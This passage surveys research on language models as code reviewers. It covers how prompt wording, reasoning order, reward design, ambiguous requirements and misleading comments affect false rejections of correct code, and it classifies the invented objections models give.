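The CoderEval study by Crupi and colleagues included both orders. Their first prompt asked for a rating and a rationale, and the second asked for the rating alone. The third told the model to think step by step, then fed that reasoning back to it and asked for the answer. The fourth was CodeJudge's own prompt. These are the values of Cohen's kappa between GPT-4-turbo's verdicts and the tests:

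| Prompt | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and rationale | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Rating only | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then answer | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| CodeJudge | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Asking for a rationale made almost no difference, and reasoning first helped only a little, and not for every model. CodeLlama 34B, an older open model, agreed with the Java tests best when it gave only a rating (kappa 0.21) and less when it reasoned first (0.10). Because kappa combines both kinds of error into one number, a model could become much stricter without its kappa changing much. The table is therefore evidence of how well GPT-4-turbo judged, but it gives little information about the model's threshold.

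Outside code, the order also made little difference on a fact-checking task in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B was right 69.7% of the time when it gave its verdict first and 72.5% when it gave its justification first, while Qwen3-8B fell slightly, from 89.5% to 88.0%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) studied general-purpose judges that normally explain before they decide. Removing the explanation made weaker models much less consistent on hard comparisons, but a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

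Reasoning before the verdict has had mixed effects on false rejections. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected more correct contest programs when Moon and colleagues had it work through test cases first. The remedial prompts in the 2025 study also put the analysis first, but they mostly lowered the false rejection rate. Those prompts also dropped the request for a repair, so the order may not have caused the improvement.

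Evidence from security review suggests that models can settle on a verdict and look for reasons afterwards. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that models flagged safe functions because the code resembled typical vulnerable code, then made up a path through the program to justify the warning.

### Wording that suggests a fault

If announcing later steps changes the verdict, the wording of those steps may be responsible. The Full prompt has two steps to follow after a "no" and none after a "yes". A model could treat this as a sign that the code is faulty. It could also favour "no" because only that answer lets it carry out all the instructions, although nobody appears to have tested this second explanation.

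Such a hint could explain why asking for a repair increased false rejections in most models. It explains the effect of the Explain prompt less well. As Jin and Chen describe it, that prompt asks for reasons whether the model accepts or rejects the code, yet it more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval.

The clearest experiment on suggestive wording comes from security. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions and 435 safe counterparts, and changed only the text around the code. One version of the prompt asked the model to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines, and the other asked it to identify potential violations of the same guidelines.

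With the second wording, all eight models flagged more functions, both vulnerable and safe. GPT 5.2 caught 11 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 14 points more of the safe ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 17 and 23 points. The share of warnings that were correct barely changed, as one would expect if the models had lowered their threshold for flagging code. Models often changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual vulnerability.

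The test set was very hard, which limits what can be concluded from the flat share. In the parallel experiments on the reputation of the code's author, 49% to 55% of the warnings were right on a set where half the functions are vulnerable. The models were close to guessing, so they could not have become much worse at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. Models that are good at telling correct code from incorrect code, as GPT-4o is on HumanEval, might respond differently.

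Shahriar and colleagues also varied the stated consequences of a mistake. When the prompt said that recognising safe code avoids needless delays, the share of vulnerable functions that the models caught fell by an average of 25 percentage points compared with a neutral request. When the prompt warned that a missed vulnerability could lead to a security breach, the share changed by less than one point. A neutral request to review code may already make a model nearly as strict as it can be, which would fit the strict thresholds under the Direct prompt.

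Models react differently when told directly that code is faulty. When the prompt said an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable, instead of saying it had marked the code as safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 32 points more of the safe ones. GPT 5.2 flagged 9 and 11 points fewer, and Mistral Small 3 also flagged fewer. It is therefore not unusual for models to react to the same cue in opposite ways, as Mistral and GPT-4o did to the Explain prompt.

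Reassuring claims can influence a model's decisions just as strongly. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on code smells, which are signs of poor design. Between 40% and 72% of their decisions flipped when only the wording of the prompt changed. When the prompt claimed that the code had already passed an automated check, both models' decisions systematically followed the claim.

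The longer prompts might also change the standard of review. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a richer prompt may invite criticism of style or performance even if the task does not call for it. The model would then be judging whether a careful reviewer could object to anything in the code, rather than whether the code meets the requirement. A changed standard would affect the error rates in the same way as a stricter threshold, so d′ cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the longer prompts hint that the code is faulty.

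Different wordings could separate the two. One prompt might ask for reasons only after a "yes", and another might ask for an explanation but say that style, speed and unmentioned inputs do not count. Jin and Chen tested only one wording of each prompt and name this as a weakness of their study.

### Training that rewards finding faults

Training could explain why a model reacts so strongly to a request for faults. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a higher reward more likely. In code review, finding a fault is easier to reward than approving correct code, because a single counterexample proves a program faulty, while passing any number of tests does not prove it correct.

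In an early case, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in 2024 to critique model-written code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recounts that these critics caught more bugs than people working alone, and that on code with naturally occurring errors, their critiques were preferred to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, more often than a person and a critic working together did. This made invented bugs a known problem for trained critics, but it did not establish that the reward had caused them.

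Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, to judge MBPP programs, half correct and half with one planted bug. A CORRECT answer earned a fixed reward *b*, whether or not it was true. A BUGGY answer had to include a counterexample, and earned a reward *r* only if running the code confirmed the counterexample.

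If *p* is the model's chance of finding a valid counterexample in a faulty program, then claiming a bug there earns *pr* on average, compared with *b* for answering CORRECT. The higher the ratio *pr*/*b*, the more reason the model has to look for bugs. At a ratio of 0.95, both models ended up calling almost every faulty program correct. At a ratio of 2, the share of correct programs they accepted changed little during training, going from 80% to 79% for one model and from 74% to 78% for the other.

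At a ratio of 3, where the reward for a confirmed bug is a little over four times the reward for answering CORRECT, the models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs and recognised 93% and 87% of the faulty ones. They rejected this many correct programs even though a wrong rejection was never rewarded, since a correct program has no valid counterexample.

This happens because training the model to call faulty programs buggy also makes it more likely to call correct programs buggy. The correct programs in the training set counteract this, because the model earns no reward for answering BUGGY on them. From measurements made before training, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that the first effect would outweigh the second above a ratio of about 2.2, which agrees with the results at 2 and 3. When they trained the Qwen model on faulty programs alone, at a ratio of only 1.25, its acceptance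 of correct programs fell from 80% to zero within 30 steps.

Most of these conditions had a single run per model, and both models are far smaller than GPT-4o or Claude. Even so, the experiment shows that rewarding confirmed bugs can produce over-rejection even when wrong rejections are never rewarded. It also shows that the outcome depends on the size of the reward and on whether the training set includes correct programs.

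Training on repairs can have a similar effect. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models to fix faulty programs, rewarding them only on whether the result passed its tests. Before and after the training, they asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The share left untouched fell from 30.6% to 19.3% for the smallest model, and from 36.6% to 30.7% and from 31.1% to 26.9% for the two larger ones.

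A second reward, which also favoured edits the repair needed, raised all three figures to between 46% and 52%. That training included no correct programs either, so a model can learn some restraint from faulty code alone if needless edits lower its reward. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes another way to penalise false alarms, for a model that learns to write tests for proposed repairs. Its reward rises with the average of the share of correct repairs that pass the tests and the share of incorrect repairs that fail them. Tests that reject every repair would therefore score no better than tests that accept every repair.

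Current commercial models also change correct code when asked to fix it. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left 48.0% of the correct programs untouched, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 31.0%. A model may tidy up code it considers correct, so an edit doesn't always mean the model rejected the code. But some edits broke working code, and 9.3% of the programs failed their tests after GPT-5.6 Sol had finished.

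A model's training could explain why a particular request leads it to reject more code, though training alone cannot explain a difference between two prompts, because the model is the same under both. If nearly every program the model had to repair during training was faulty, it would learn to treat a request for a repair as a sign that something is wrong. That would fit the rise in false rejections from the Explain prompt to the Full prompt. It would not account for GPT-4o's jump from Direct to Explain, because the Explain prompt doesn't mention repair. That jump still has no tested explanation.

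## Features of the requirement and the code that lead to rejection

Even when the prompt stays the same, a reviewer model accepts some correct programs and rejects others, so part of the cause must be in the requirement and the code.

### Requirements with two readings

Many MBPP descriptions are a single sentence, which can leave room for two different programs. Take this invented requirement in the same style: "Write a function to find the second largest number in a list." The reference solution sorts the list and returns the last item but one:

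```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

For `[5, 5, 3]` this returns 5. A reviewer might object (also invented): "No. The largest number is 5, so the second largest is 3." Running the code confirms the output, but whether 5 is wrong depends on whether the two fives count separately. They do in an auction, where the second-highest of three bids of 5, 5 and 3 is 5, but not on a menu, where the second-highest price among dishes at 5, 5 and 3 is 3. The requirement fits both readings, so the rejection is defensible.

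A requirement to return the second-largest number in a list is ambiguous if it doesn't specify whether duplicates count. If the reference solution counts them, a reviewer that assumes otherwise may reject it, and a benchmark would record that as an error because it treats the reference solution as correct. If no test contains a list in which the largest number occurs twice, a program that removes duplicates first will also pass. The benchmark then treats both programs as correct, and a reviewer that settles on one reading has to reject one of them. It could accept both only by approving any program that satisfies some reasonable reading, but the prompt used by Jin and Chen only asks whether the code satisfies the requirement. They acknowledge that a reference solution may implement just one of several valid behaviours, so a model can be marked wrong for a plausible interpretation. Adding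 one example to the requirement, such as "`second_largest([5, 5, 3])` returns 5", would remove the ambiguity.

Ambiguity also causes wrong acceptances. If the tests do include a list like `[5, 5, 3]`, a program written for the other reading fails them, and a reviewer that approves it is counted as wrong. Crupi and colleagues inspected 15 wrong acceptances and 15 wrong rejections from each of their eight models. They attributed 27% of the wrong acceptances to ambiguous requirements and remarked that these were not really failures of the models. They do not list ambiguity among the causes of wrong rejections.

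The evidence that ambiguity causes over-rejection is therefore indirect and comes mainly from the higher rejection rates on MBPP. Under the Direct prompt, the false rejection rate is 9 or 10 percentage points higher on MBPP than on HumanEval for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 17 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B, 25 for Mistral Small and 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five models received the same descriptions, so if vague wording explains these increases, its effect must vary greatly from model to model.

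Choosing the wrong reading of an ambiguous description by chance could not produce the highest rejection rates. If every MBPP description had two equally plausible readings, a reviewer that chose one at random and made no other mistakes would reject half of the reference solutions, but Claude, Mistral Small and Llama rejected between 59% and 75%. To reach those rates through ambiguity alone, a model would have to reject code whenever it failed under at least one reading the model considered.

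### Code that the reviewer cannot see

A function may also depend on code that is not in the prompt. Suppose the requirement is "Check whether two names match, ignoring capital letters", and the function is the single line `return clean(a) == clean(b)`. The function is correct if `clean` converts text to lower case, but faulty if it only strips spaces. A reviewer that sees only this line cannot tell which is true, and cannot say so if the prompt allows only yes or no. A strict reviewer will tend to answer no.

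This cannot explain the over-rejection that Jin and Chen measured, because their benchmarks consist of small functions that need no other code. When Crupi and colleagues checked the self-contained functions in CoderEval, their findings about how well the models judged overall and which model was best did not change. They did not report separate false rejection rates for those functions, so a modest effect on wrong rejections is still possible.

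Their manual inspection suggests that missing context leads to approval more often than to rejection. It accounted for 32% of the wrong acceptances, typically because the model lacked the information that a correct solution had to use a particular object from the project. It accounted for less than a fifth of the wrong rejections, and some of those were complaints about parts of the standard Java library, whose source a model should not need to see.

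Reviews of real projects could be worse affected, because a single change may depend on code in many other files. Neither study tested such reviews.

### Comments, names and unused code

Moon and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict depends on details that don't affect what a program does. They used the contest programs described earlier, written in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. After removing the original comments, they made six separate changes to every program and asked the models to judge each version.

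One change added the comment "correct code" at the top of the program. Two others added a comment there saying that an expert or a beginner wrote the program. A fourth added two or three comments that misdescribed the program's behaviour. OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote these, and was told to make them wrong but to use words from the task description. The fifth change replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and the sixth inserted a function that the program never calls.

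The table shows how each change affected GPT-4o's acceptance rates, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest values across the five languages.

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that misdescribe the code | −26.7 to −22.4 | −19.4 to −15.2 |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | −6.4 to −4.2 | −7.9 to −4.0 |
| One unused function | −7.0 to −2.9 | −4.1 to +4.5 |
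| Random 24-letter variable names | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.4 to +7.7 |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | −0.1 to +4.1 | +0.8 to +4.3 |
| Comment "correct code" | +5.3 to +7.8 | +9.0 to +12.3 |

The misleading comments had by far the largest effect on correct code. In Java, GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct programs without them and 59.8% with them. Moon and colleagues give the example of the comment "Make an empty tuple" in a program that creates an empty list. They also describe a case in which the model used the false description in its reasoning to justify the rejection.

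The question in the prompt was whether the code implements the task, and a comment that contradicts the code does not affect that. A human reviewer might well object to such a comment, though, and real programs contain them when someone changes the code and forgets to update the comment.

The misleading comments mainly made GPT-4o stricter about accepting code. Calculations from the published rates show that they raised its threshold by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in every language. They also made it somewhat worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, lowering d′, the measure of this ability, by 0.2 to 0.4. By contrast, d′ barely changed under the Explain prompt.

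When the comments were misleading, all six models accepted fewer correct programs in every language, with drops of 10 to 31 percentage points. Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust, partly because Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdicts less than the 70B version. However, the 8B model already accepted few correct programs. In Python, its acceptance rate fell from 12% to 2%, so the 10-point drop removed most of its approvals.

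All ten versions of the beginner comment also warn that the code may be wrong, for example by saying that it "might not work as intended", so a reviewer could be reacting to the warning rather than to the author's inexperience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted more strongly to the comment than GPT-4o, accepting 9 to 19 points fewer correct programs, while Llama 3.1 70B hardly reacted in most languages.

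The expert comments also described the code as correct, but they affected GPT-4o less than the two-word comment "correct code". That short comment raised acceptance of correct programs for every model in every language, by 5 to 8 points for GPT-4o and by as much as 35 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers added it to the faulty programs too, so it gave no information about whether a program was correct.

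Even so, the falsely reassuring comment improved Llama 3.1 70B's separation score in all five languages. In Python, the share of correct programs that this model accepted rose from 49% to 83%, and the share of faulty ones from 17% to 42%. The model had been too strict, so the comment helped by making it more lenient. GPT-4o was already lenient on these programs, and the same comment led it to accept more additional faulty programs than additional correct ones.

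### Long names and extra code

Long random names made Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept more correct programs, by 2 to 5 points for Gemini and 2 to 9 for Claude. Their acceptance of faulty programs rose more, by 4 to 12 points for Gemini and 8 to 13 for Claude. The names did not consistently make GPT-4o accept more correct code.

One explanation is that meaningless names make faults harder to find. The name `total` indicates what value the variable should hold, so a reviewer can more easily notice a mistake in calculating it. But this does not explain why the length of a random name would matter, because two random letters mean as little as 48.

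Moon and colleagues varied the length of names in the Python programs given to Gemini. One-letter names made it slightly stricter than the original names did, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and this leniency generally grew with length. They suggest that the model treats longer names as a sign of sophistication, though the experiment shows only that length has an effect.

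Adding more unused code also made Gemini accept more programs. Eight unused functions raised the average length of the correct Python programs from 327 to 1,938 characters. Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 80% to 89% for correct programs and from 37% to 53% for faulty ones. A single unused function had no consistent effect across the models, and made GPT-4o reject more correct programs. The researchers suggest that a little irrelevant code may make a model less likely to judge the program coherent, which would offset a preference for longer code.

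These cues can change how strict a reviewer is, but most of the models were already strict without them. The unaltered programs had no comments, and the models still rejected between 10% and 88% of the correct ones, depending on the model and language.

### Equivalent rewrites

Moon and colleagues had the models judge both the original and the altered programs, so a change in the acceptance rate can be traced to the alteration. The rewriting test by Crupi and colleagues lacks that control. In that test, GPT-4-turbo reversed its approval of 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

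Zhao and colleagues warn that a model can give different verdicts on the same case even when the instructions stay fixed. In the extreme case, if GPT-4-turbo accepted correct code at random, at its overall rates of 72% in Java and 46% in Python, it would reject 28% of the accepted Java functions and 54% of the accepted Python functions on a second look, without any rewriting. The observed rejection rates are lower, so instability alone could in principle account for them. The model's verdicts are presumably much steadier than random draws, in which case the rewrites did contribute, but the experiment does not show by how much.

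The results also don't show that GPT-4-turbo is less stable on Python than on Java, because the two languages had different mixes of rewrites. A quarter of the Java functions had a loop converted from one form to another, compared with 3% of the Python functions. The Python rewrites more often swapped two independent statements, reversed the branches of an `if`, or renamed a variable. The results include only one overall figure per language, so they don't show which kind of rewrite changed the most verdicts.

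The small average effect of renaming on GPT-4o is consistent with this test. An acceptance rate can stay almost the same while many individual verdicts change, as long as similar numbers switch in each direction. These changes matter to developers because a correct function could pass or fail review depending on how its author happened to write a loop.

### Human-written and model-written code

Crupi and colleagues report that language models systematically underestimate human-written code and overestimate code written by models. They measure this with a bias coefficient, the average verdict minus the average test result. On Java, the eight judges' average coefficient was −0.37 for human-written functions and positive for each model's code.

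The measure itself accounts for part of that contrast. The human-written functions all pass their tests, so their coefficient cannot rise above zero. Much of the model-written code fails its tests, and approving the failing code can raise the coefficient.

A judge that approves 60% of all functions at random, whoever wrote them, would have a coefficient of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for human code that always passes and 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3 for model-written code of which 30% passes. The coefficients would suggest a strong preference for one kind of author, even though the judge approves both at the same rate.

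A fair comparison of acceptance rates uses only functions that pass their tests. The paper does not give this rate for model-written code, but its other results allow an estimate. GPT-4-turbo's acceptance rates for correct and faulty Java functions, combined with its coefficients, imply that about 32% of the model-written Java functions pass and that it accepted about 81% of those. It accepted 53% of the human-written functions that pass. The gap of roughly 28 points is too large to come from the measure alone, so GPT-4-turbo rejected a larger share of the correct human-written code than of the correct model-written code in this collection.

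This does not show that human authorship caused the gap, because problem difficulty may still explain it. A problem that all eight models solved contributes eight passing model-written solutions but only one human-written one, so easy problems make up a larger share of the passing model-written code than of the human-written code.

Hidden code could also contribute to the gap between human and model code. The models wrote their solutions from only a description and a function signature, so their passing solutions probably depend less on project-specific helpers than the human ones do. That would give a reviewer less to object to. The check on self-contained functions could test this, but the paper does not report whether the gap persisted for those functions.

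The researchers suggest that models rejected human code because it seems less natural to them. If so, one might expect each model to favour its own code over that of other models. GPT-4-turbo did, but only negligibly, and the other judges did not. Models might still prefer a style that they share. Testing this would require human-written and model-written solutions that pass the tests for the same self-contained problems, so that neither difficulty nor missing context could explain a difference.

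## The reasons models give for rejecting correct code

When a reviewer model rejects a correct program and has to explain why, it usually names a fault that the program does not have. Jin and Chen (2026) sorted these explanations into twelve categories to find out which false claims are most common. The kind of claim determines how a developer can check it.

### Twelve kinds of false objection

Take this constructed requirement: "Given a list of daily temperatures and a limit, return the length of the longest run of consecutive days at or above the limit." The following function meets it:

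```python
def longest_run(temps, limit):
    best = current = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t >= limit:
            current += 1
            best = max(best, current)
        else:
            current = 0
    return best
```

The variable `current` counts the warm days in the present run and returns to 0 after a cold day, while `best` keeps the highest count so far.

The table lists Jin and Chen's categories, starting with the four most common. Every example is an invented objection to `longest_run`.

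| Category | What the model does | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | Claims that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often without an input that proves it | "`best` changes only when a run ends, so the function misses a run that lasts to the final day." |
| Added requirement | Rejects the code for breaking a condition that the requirement does not contain | "The function should also return the day on which the run began." |
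| Boundary error | Claims an off-by-one mistake or a wrong limit where the code is right | "The count starts at 0, so a three-day run comes out as two." |
| Misread requirement | Overlooks or misinterprets part of the requirement | "The function should count every day at or above the limit, but it returns 1 for `[21, 15, 22]` with a limit of 20." |
| Overthought edge case | Insists on an extreme case that the requirement does not mention or the code already handles | "The function does not deal with an empty list." |
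| Assumed type | Assumes a stricter or different input format | "The temperatures may be text, such as '21 °C'." |
| Imagined runtime error | Predicts a crash without evidence | "`max` will fail if no day reaches the limit." |
| Performance complaint | Treats speed as a requirement | "Calling `max` on every warm day is inefficient." |
| Readability complaint | Objects to style | "`t` is not a descriptive name." |
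| Precision error | Objects to the rounding of decimals without support from the requirement | "Rounding could push a reading of 20.0 below the limit." |
| Vague description | Gives no evidence or specific failure | "The function does not fully meet the requirement." |
| Other | Makes an objection that fits nowhere else | "The function has no licence notice." |

The example of a logic error would be true of a slightly different function, one that updated `best` only after a cold day and so missed a run at the end of the list. This function updates `best` on every warm day, and `longest_run([15, 21, 22], 20)` correctly returns 2. The boundary claim is also false, because `longest_run([20, 20, 20], 20)` returns 3.

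Running the code doesn't help with the added requirement, because the function really doesn't return the day the run began. The developer has to check the original requirement to see that it doesn't include that day.

The misread requirement is more deceptive. The function does return 1 for `[21, 15, 22]`, so a developer who only ran that input might think the model was right. But the output the model expected is wrong, because the requirement concerns consecutive days and the two warm days are not adjacent. To refute this objection by running the code, the developer needs a correct expected output as well as an input.

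Jin and Chen suggest that models make so many false boundary claims because boundary mistakes are common in real code, and the models treat this as proof that the code under review contains one. This would fit the evidence above from security review that models flag safe functions for resembling vulnerable ones. The constructed logic error shows how such a claim could arise, since it describes a plausible bug in this type of function.

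### How often each reason appears

Jin and Chen gave each of 4,190 rationales for wrong rejections a single label.

| Category | Rationales | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 2,018 | 48.2% |
| Added requirement | 589 | 14.1% |
| Boundary error | 553 | 13.2% |
| Misread requirement | 492 | 11.7% |
| The other eight categories together | 538 | 12.8% |

Complaints about performance, readability and precision make up only part of the last row. The Full prompt's instruction to ignore indentation and type hints may have prevented some complaints about style. Still, style seems to be a small part of the problem, even though Jin and Chen designed one of their 2025 prompts partly to keep models from objecting to it.

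These percentages mostly reflect how the models judged MBPP, the collection with the vaguest descriptions. Only the Explain and Full prompts ask for a rationale. The published rejection rates under those prompts imply about 4,500 wrong rejections, roughly 300 more than Jin and Chen classified. About 77% of the 4,500 come from MBPP. Models might add or misread fewer requirements if the descriptions were more precise.

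The 4,190 rationales concern at most about 740 different programs. A reference solution that all five models reject under both prompts can contribute ten rationales. The distribution combines the two prompts, so it does not show whether asking for a repair changes the reasons for rejection as well as the number of rejections.

### Differences between models

All five models had the same four most common categories, with logic error first for each. Jin and Chen also describe differences between the models, but they compare counts of rationales, and some models rejected far more correct code than others. The table therefore adds an estimate of each model's wrong rejections, calculated from the published rates under the Explain and Full prompts.

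| Reviewer model | Logic errors | Estimated wrong rejections | Logic errors as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 470 | 1,090 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 220 | 510 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 396 | 780 | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 405 | 820 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 527 | 1,310 | 40% |

Llama made the most false claims of a logic error because it rejected so much code. Jin and Chen treat these claims as characteristic of Llama, but they make up a smaller share of its rejections than of any other model's. Gemini made few such claims because it rejected less code, and their share of its rejections is the same as GPT-4o's.

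Two of the reported differences are better supported. Llama gave an added requirement as its reason 217 times, about 17% of its estimated wrong rejections, compared with 12% for the other four models combined. GPT-4o made 169 false boundary claims, about 16% of its total, compared with 11% for the others. Gemini misread the requirement only 47 times, but that is 9% of its rejections, close to the 11% for the others. Because the estimates include some rejections that Jin and Chen did not classify, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

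### Sorting rejections by cause

Jin and Chen's categories mainly describe the content of the model's explanations. Crupi and colleagues tried to identify what caused the errors in the 120 randomly chosen wrong rejections from the manual inspection mentioned earlier. Three researchers first worked independently through a small batch, reading the prompt, function, verdict and rationale and writing one or more labels for the cause of each error. They then agreed on a common set of labels and brought in a fourth researcher. Two people labelled each remaining case, adding new labels where necessary, and two further researchers settled disagreements.

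The most common cause, at 33%, was "artificial hallucination", in which the model criticised a statement that did not appear in the function or complained that the function lacked a feature that it had. The second most common, at 19%, was misunderstanding a statement that was there. Less common causes included missing context and attention to qualities other than correctness, such as efficiency. In a few cases the function was faulty but had passed weak tests, so the model was right to reject it.

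The sample is small, so the 33% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Each model contributed the same number of cases, so GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accounts for only 15 of the 120. Another 90 come from six smaller open models, some of which agreed with the tests no more often than chance. The percentages may not represent the mistakes of stronger reviewers well.

The two schemes only partly match. The table pairs each cause with the category that Jin and Chen's definitions suggest, again using invented objections to `longest_run` as examples.

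| Cause in the study by Crupi and colleagues | Constructed example | Likely category in Jin and Chen's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination about the code | "The function never sets `current` back to 0." | Logic error |
| Misunderstood statement | "The `>=` test leaves out days exactly at the limit." | Boundary error |
| Missing context | "`max` does not exist." | Imagined runtime error |
| Attention to something other than correctness | "The function has no comments." | Readability complaint |

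The pairs are not fixed, since a model that misunderstood how `max` works might claim a logic error, and a hallucinated statement could lead to a false boundary claim. The logic error category can include both hallucinations and misunderstandings, though a developer would check them differently. The developer can refute the hallucination in the table by looking for the line that resets `current`. The misunderstanding is about a line that really exists, so the developer has to know what `>=` means or test a day exactly at the limit.

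Jin and Chen's scheme has no category for a correct rejection of a faulty function that passed its tests. They count every program in this part of their analysis as correct, so an accurate objection to a faulty reference solution would get the same label as a false one. For example, the HumanEval function described earlier treats 31 December as an invalid date. If the edition they used still has that fault, a model that noticed it would be counted as having made a false claim, probably of a logic error.

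Added and misread requirements, which make up a quarter of Jin and Chen's cases, also match none of the causes that Crupi and colleagues discuss for wrong rejections. The cases that Crupi and colleagues call hallucinations include complaints that the code fails a real requirement when it actually meets it. When a model adds a requirement, the code does lack the feature, but nobody asked for it. The difference between the studies could come from the problems, the models or the people who chose the labels.

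Papers use the word "hallucination" differently. Jin and Chen use it for an invented requirement, while Crupi and colleagues use it for a false claim about the code. *HalluJudge* (2026) is closer to the second use, applying the word to review comments that are inconsistent with the code change or its surroundings. Its example is a warning about SQL injection, an attack through database queries, on a change that involves no database query. Jin and Chen acknowledge that they did not match their categories to established definitions of hallucination.

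Jin and Chen's models gave the verdict before the explanation. The categories therefore describe the explanations the models gave for rejecting code, which may not be the actual causes of the rejections.

### Overlaps between the categories

Logic error is the largest of Jin and Chen's categories, at 48.2%, and one of the loosest. It can include precise claims about a line of code, which a developer can test in seconds, and general assertions that the algorithm is wrong, which are of little use to a developer. The figure does not separate the two. A general assertion could also count as a vague description.

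Boundary errors are logic errors too. The invented objection about a run that lasts to the final day is listed above as a logic error, but another person could reasonably call it a boundary error because it concerns the end of the list. A misread requirement can also look like a logic error. If the model had written only "The function wrongly resets its count", nobody could tell that it had overlooked the word "consecutive".

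The categories overlap partly because they use different criteria. A boundary error is defined by where the supposed fault is, a misread requirement by what the model got wrong, and a vague description by how well the objection is argued, so one objection can fit all three.

Jin and Chen's rule labels each rationale only by its main reason, which also hides secondary complaints. If a model objected to the final day, the empty list and the name `t` in the same rationale, the complaint about the name would not be counted. Style complaints may therefore be common in the text developers read, even if they are rarely the main reason for a rejection.

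Combining categories makes the results less sensitive to these choices. Logic and boundary errors, which are claims about what the code does, add up to 61.4%. Added and misread requirements, which are mistakes about what the code should do, add up to 25.8%. Jin and Chen's conclusion that models mostly claim functional faults, not poor style, does not depend on how one separates logic errors from boundary errors. The order of the smaller categories might depend on it, because moving just 37 rationales from logic error to boundary error would put boundary errors ahead of added requirements.

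Jin and Chen do not say who or what assigned the labels, or how often two labellers agreed. They used GPT-4o to assess rationales in two other parts of the study, so a model may have assigned these labels too. Agreement between two models would show that the labels were consistent, not that they were accurate, as *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes of the two models it used to label Claude 5.5 models' reviews of proposed fixes.

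People also find this kind of sorting difficult. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts labelled 60 review comments as a real bug, a valid suggestion or noise. Each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Twelve overlapping categories would probably produce more disagreement than three.

People may disagree about whether a finding is false. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five people examined 24 reported mismatches between a program and its written description, with access to the relevant passage and links to the source code. On the 18 findings on which all five gave a verdict, pairs agreed 61% of the time on average, compared with about 55% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was only 0.13.

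### Reasons for false findings in other kinds of review

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) studied program verification, where a model must decide whether a stated property of a program always holds. It collected 148 false alarms from 14 models and had Claude Opus 4.7 sort them into predefined categories. The largest category, at 49%, was "incorrect reasoning". Its similarity to Jin and Chen's 48.2% for logic errors means little, because almost any false alarm involves incorrect reasoning.

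The same study has a narrower category for missed faults, in which some models confused "this program can terminate" with "this program must terminate". This category is more informative because it identifies a specific misunderstanding that someone could test for or try to correct.

Reviews of real projects give reasons for rejection that are largely absent from reviews of small, self-contained functions. *SWR-Bench* (2025) inspected 100 false findings about functionality from PR-Review, a review tool running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and sorted them into categories developed from the cases themselves. In one category, the tool applied a programming rule rigidly and ignored surrounding code that made the change consistent. In another, which made up 13% of the false findings, the tool didn't know the project's own conventions. The researchers concluded that such tools have trouble understanding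 the developer's intent as well as the code.

Developers replying to automated reviews also often say that the flagged code was intentional. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined why developers rejected reviews from CodeRabbit, an AI review tool. The most common reasons were that the reported issue was false (43.3%) and that the code reflected an intentional design trade-off (23.7%). *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) covered comments by Copilot, Codex and Cursor, and found that intentional design was the most common reason, followed by incorrect suggestions.

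Objecting to an intentional design is similar to adding a requirement. The reviewer may describe the code accurately but expect something its developers decided against. An outside labeller may not know the project well enough to recognise this. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, core developers wrote 81 of the 112 replies that cited an intentional design, while replies that cited an incorrect suggestion were split almost evenly between core and occasional contributors.

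## Whether the explanation supports the verdict

A developer who receives a rejection reads the explanation to decide whether to change the code. Judging whether the explanation supports the verdict involves four questions, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

Take the constructed requirement "Return the average of a list of numbers" and this faulty function:

```python
def average(numbers):
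    return sum(numbers) / (len(numbers) - 1)
```

The right verdict is "no". Each invented rationale below comes with that verdict.

| Rationale | Agrees with the verdict? | True of the code? | Names the real fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The function divides the total by the number of items, as required." | No | No | No |
| "`sum` ignores negative numbers." | Yes | No | No |
| "The result is a decimal even when the average is a whole number." | Yes | Yes | No |
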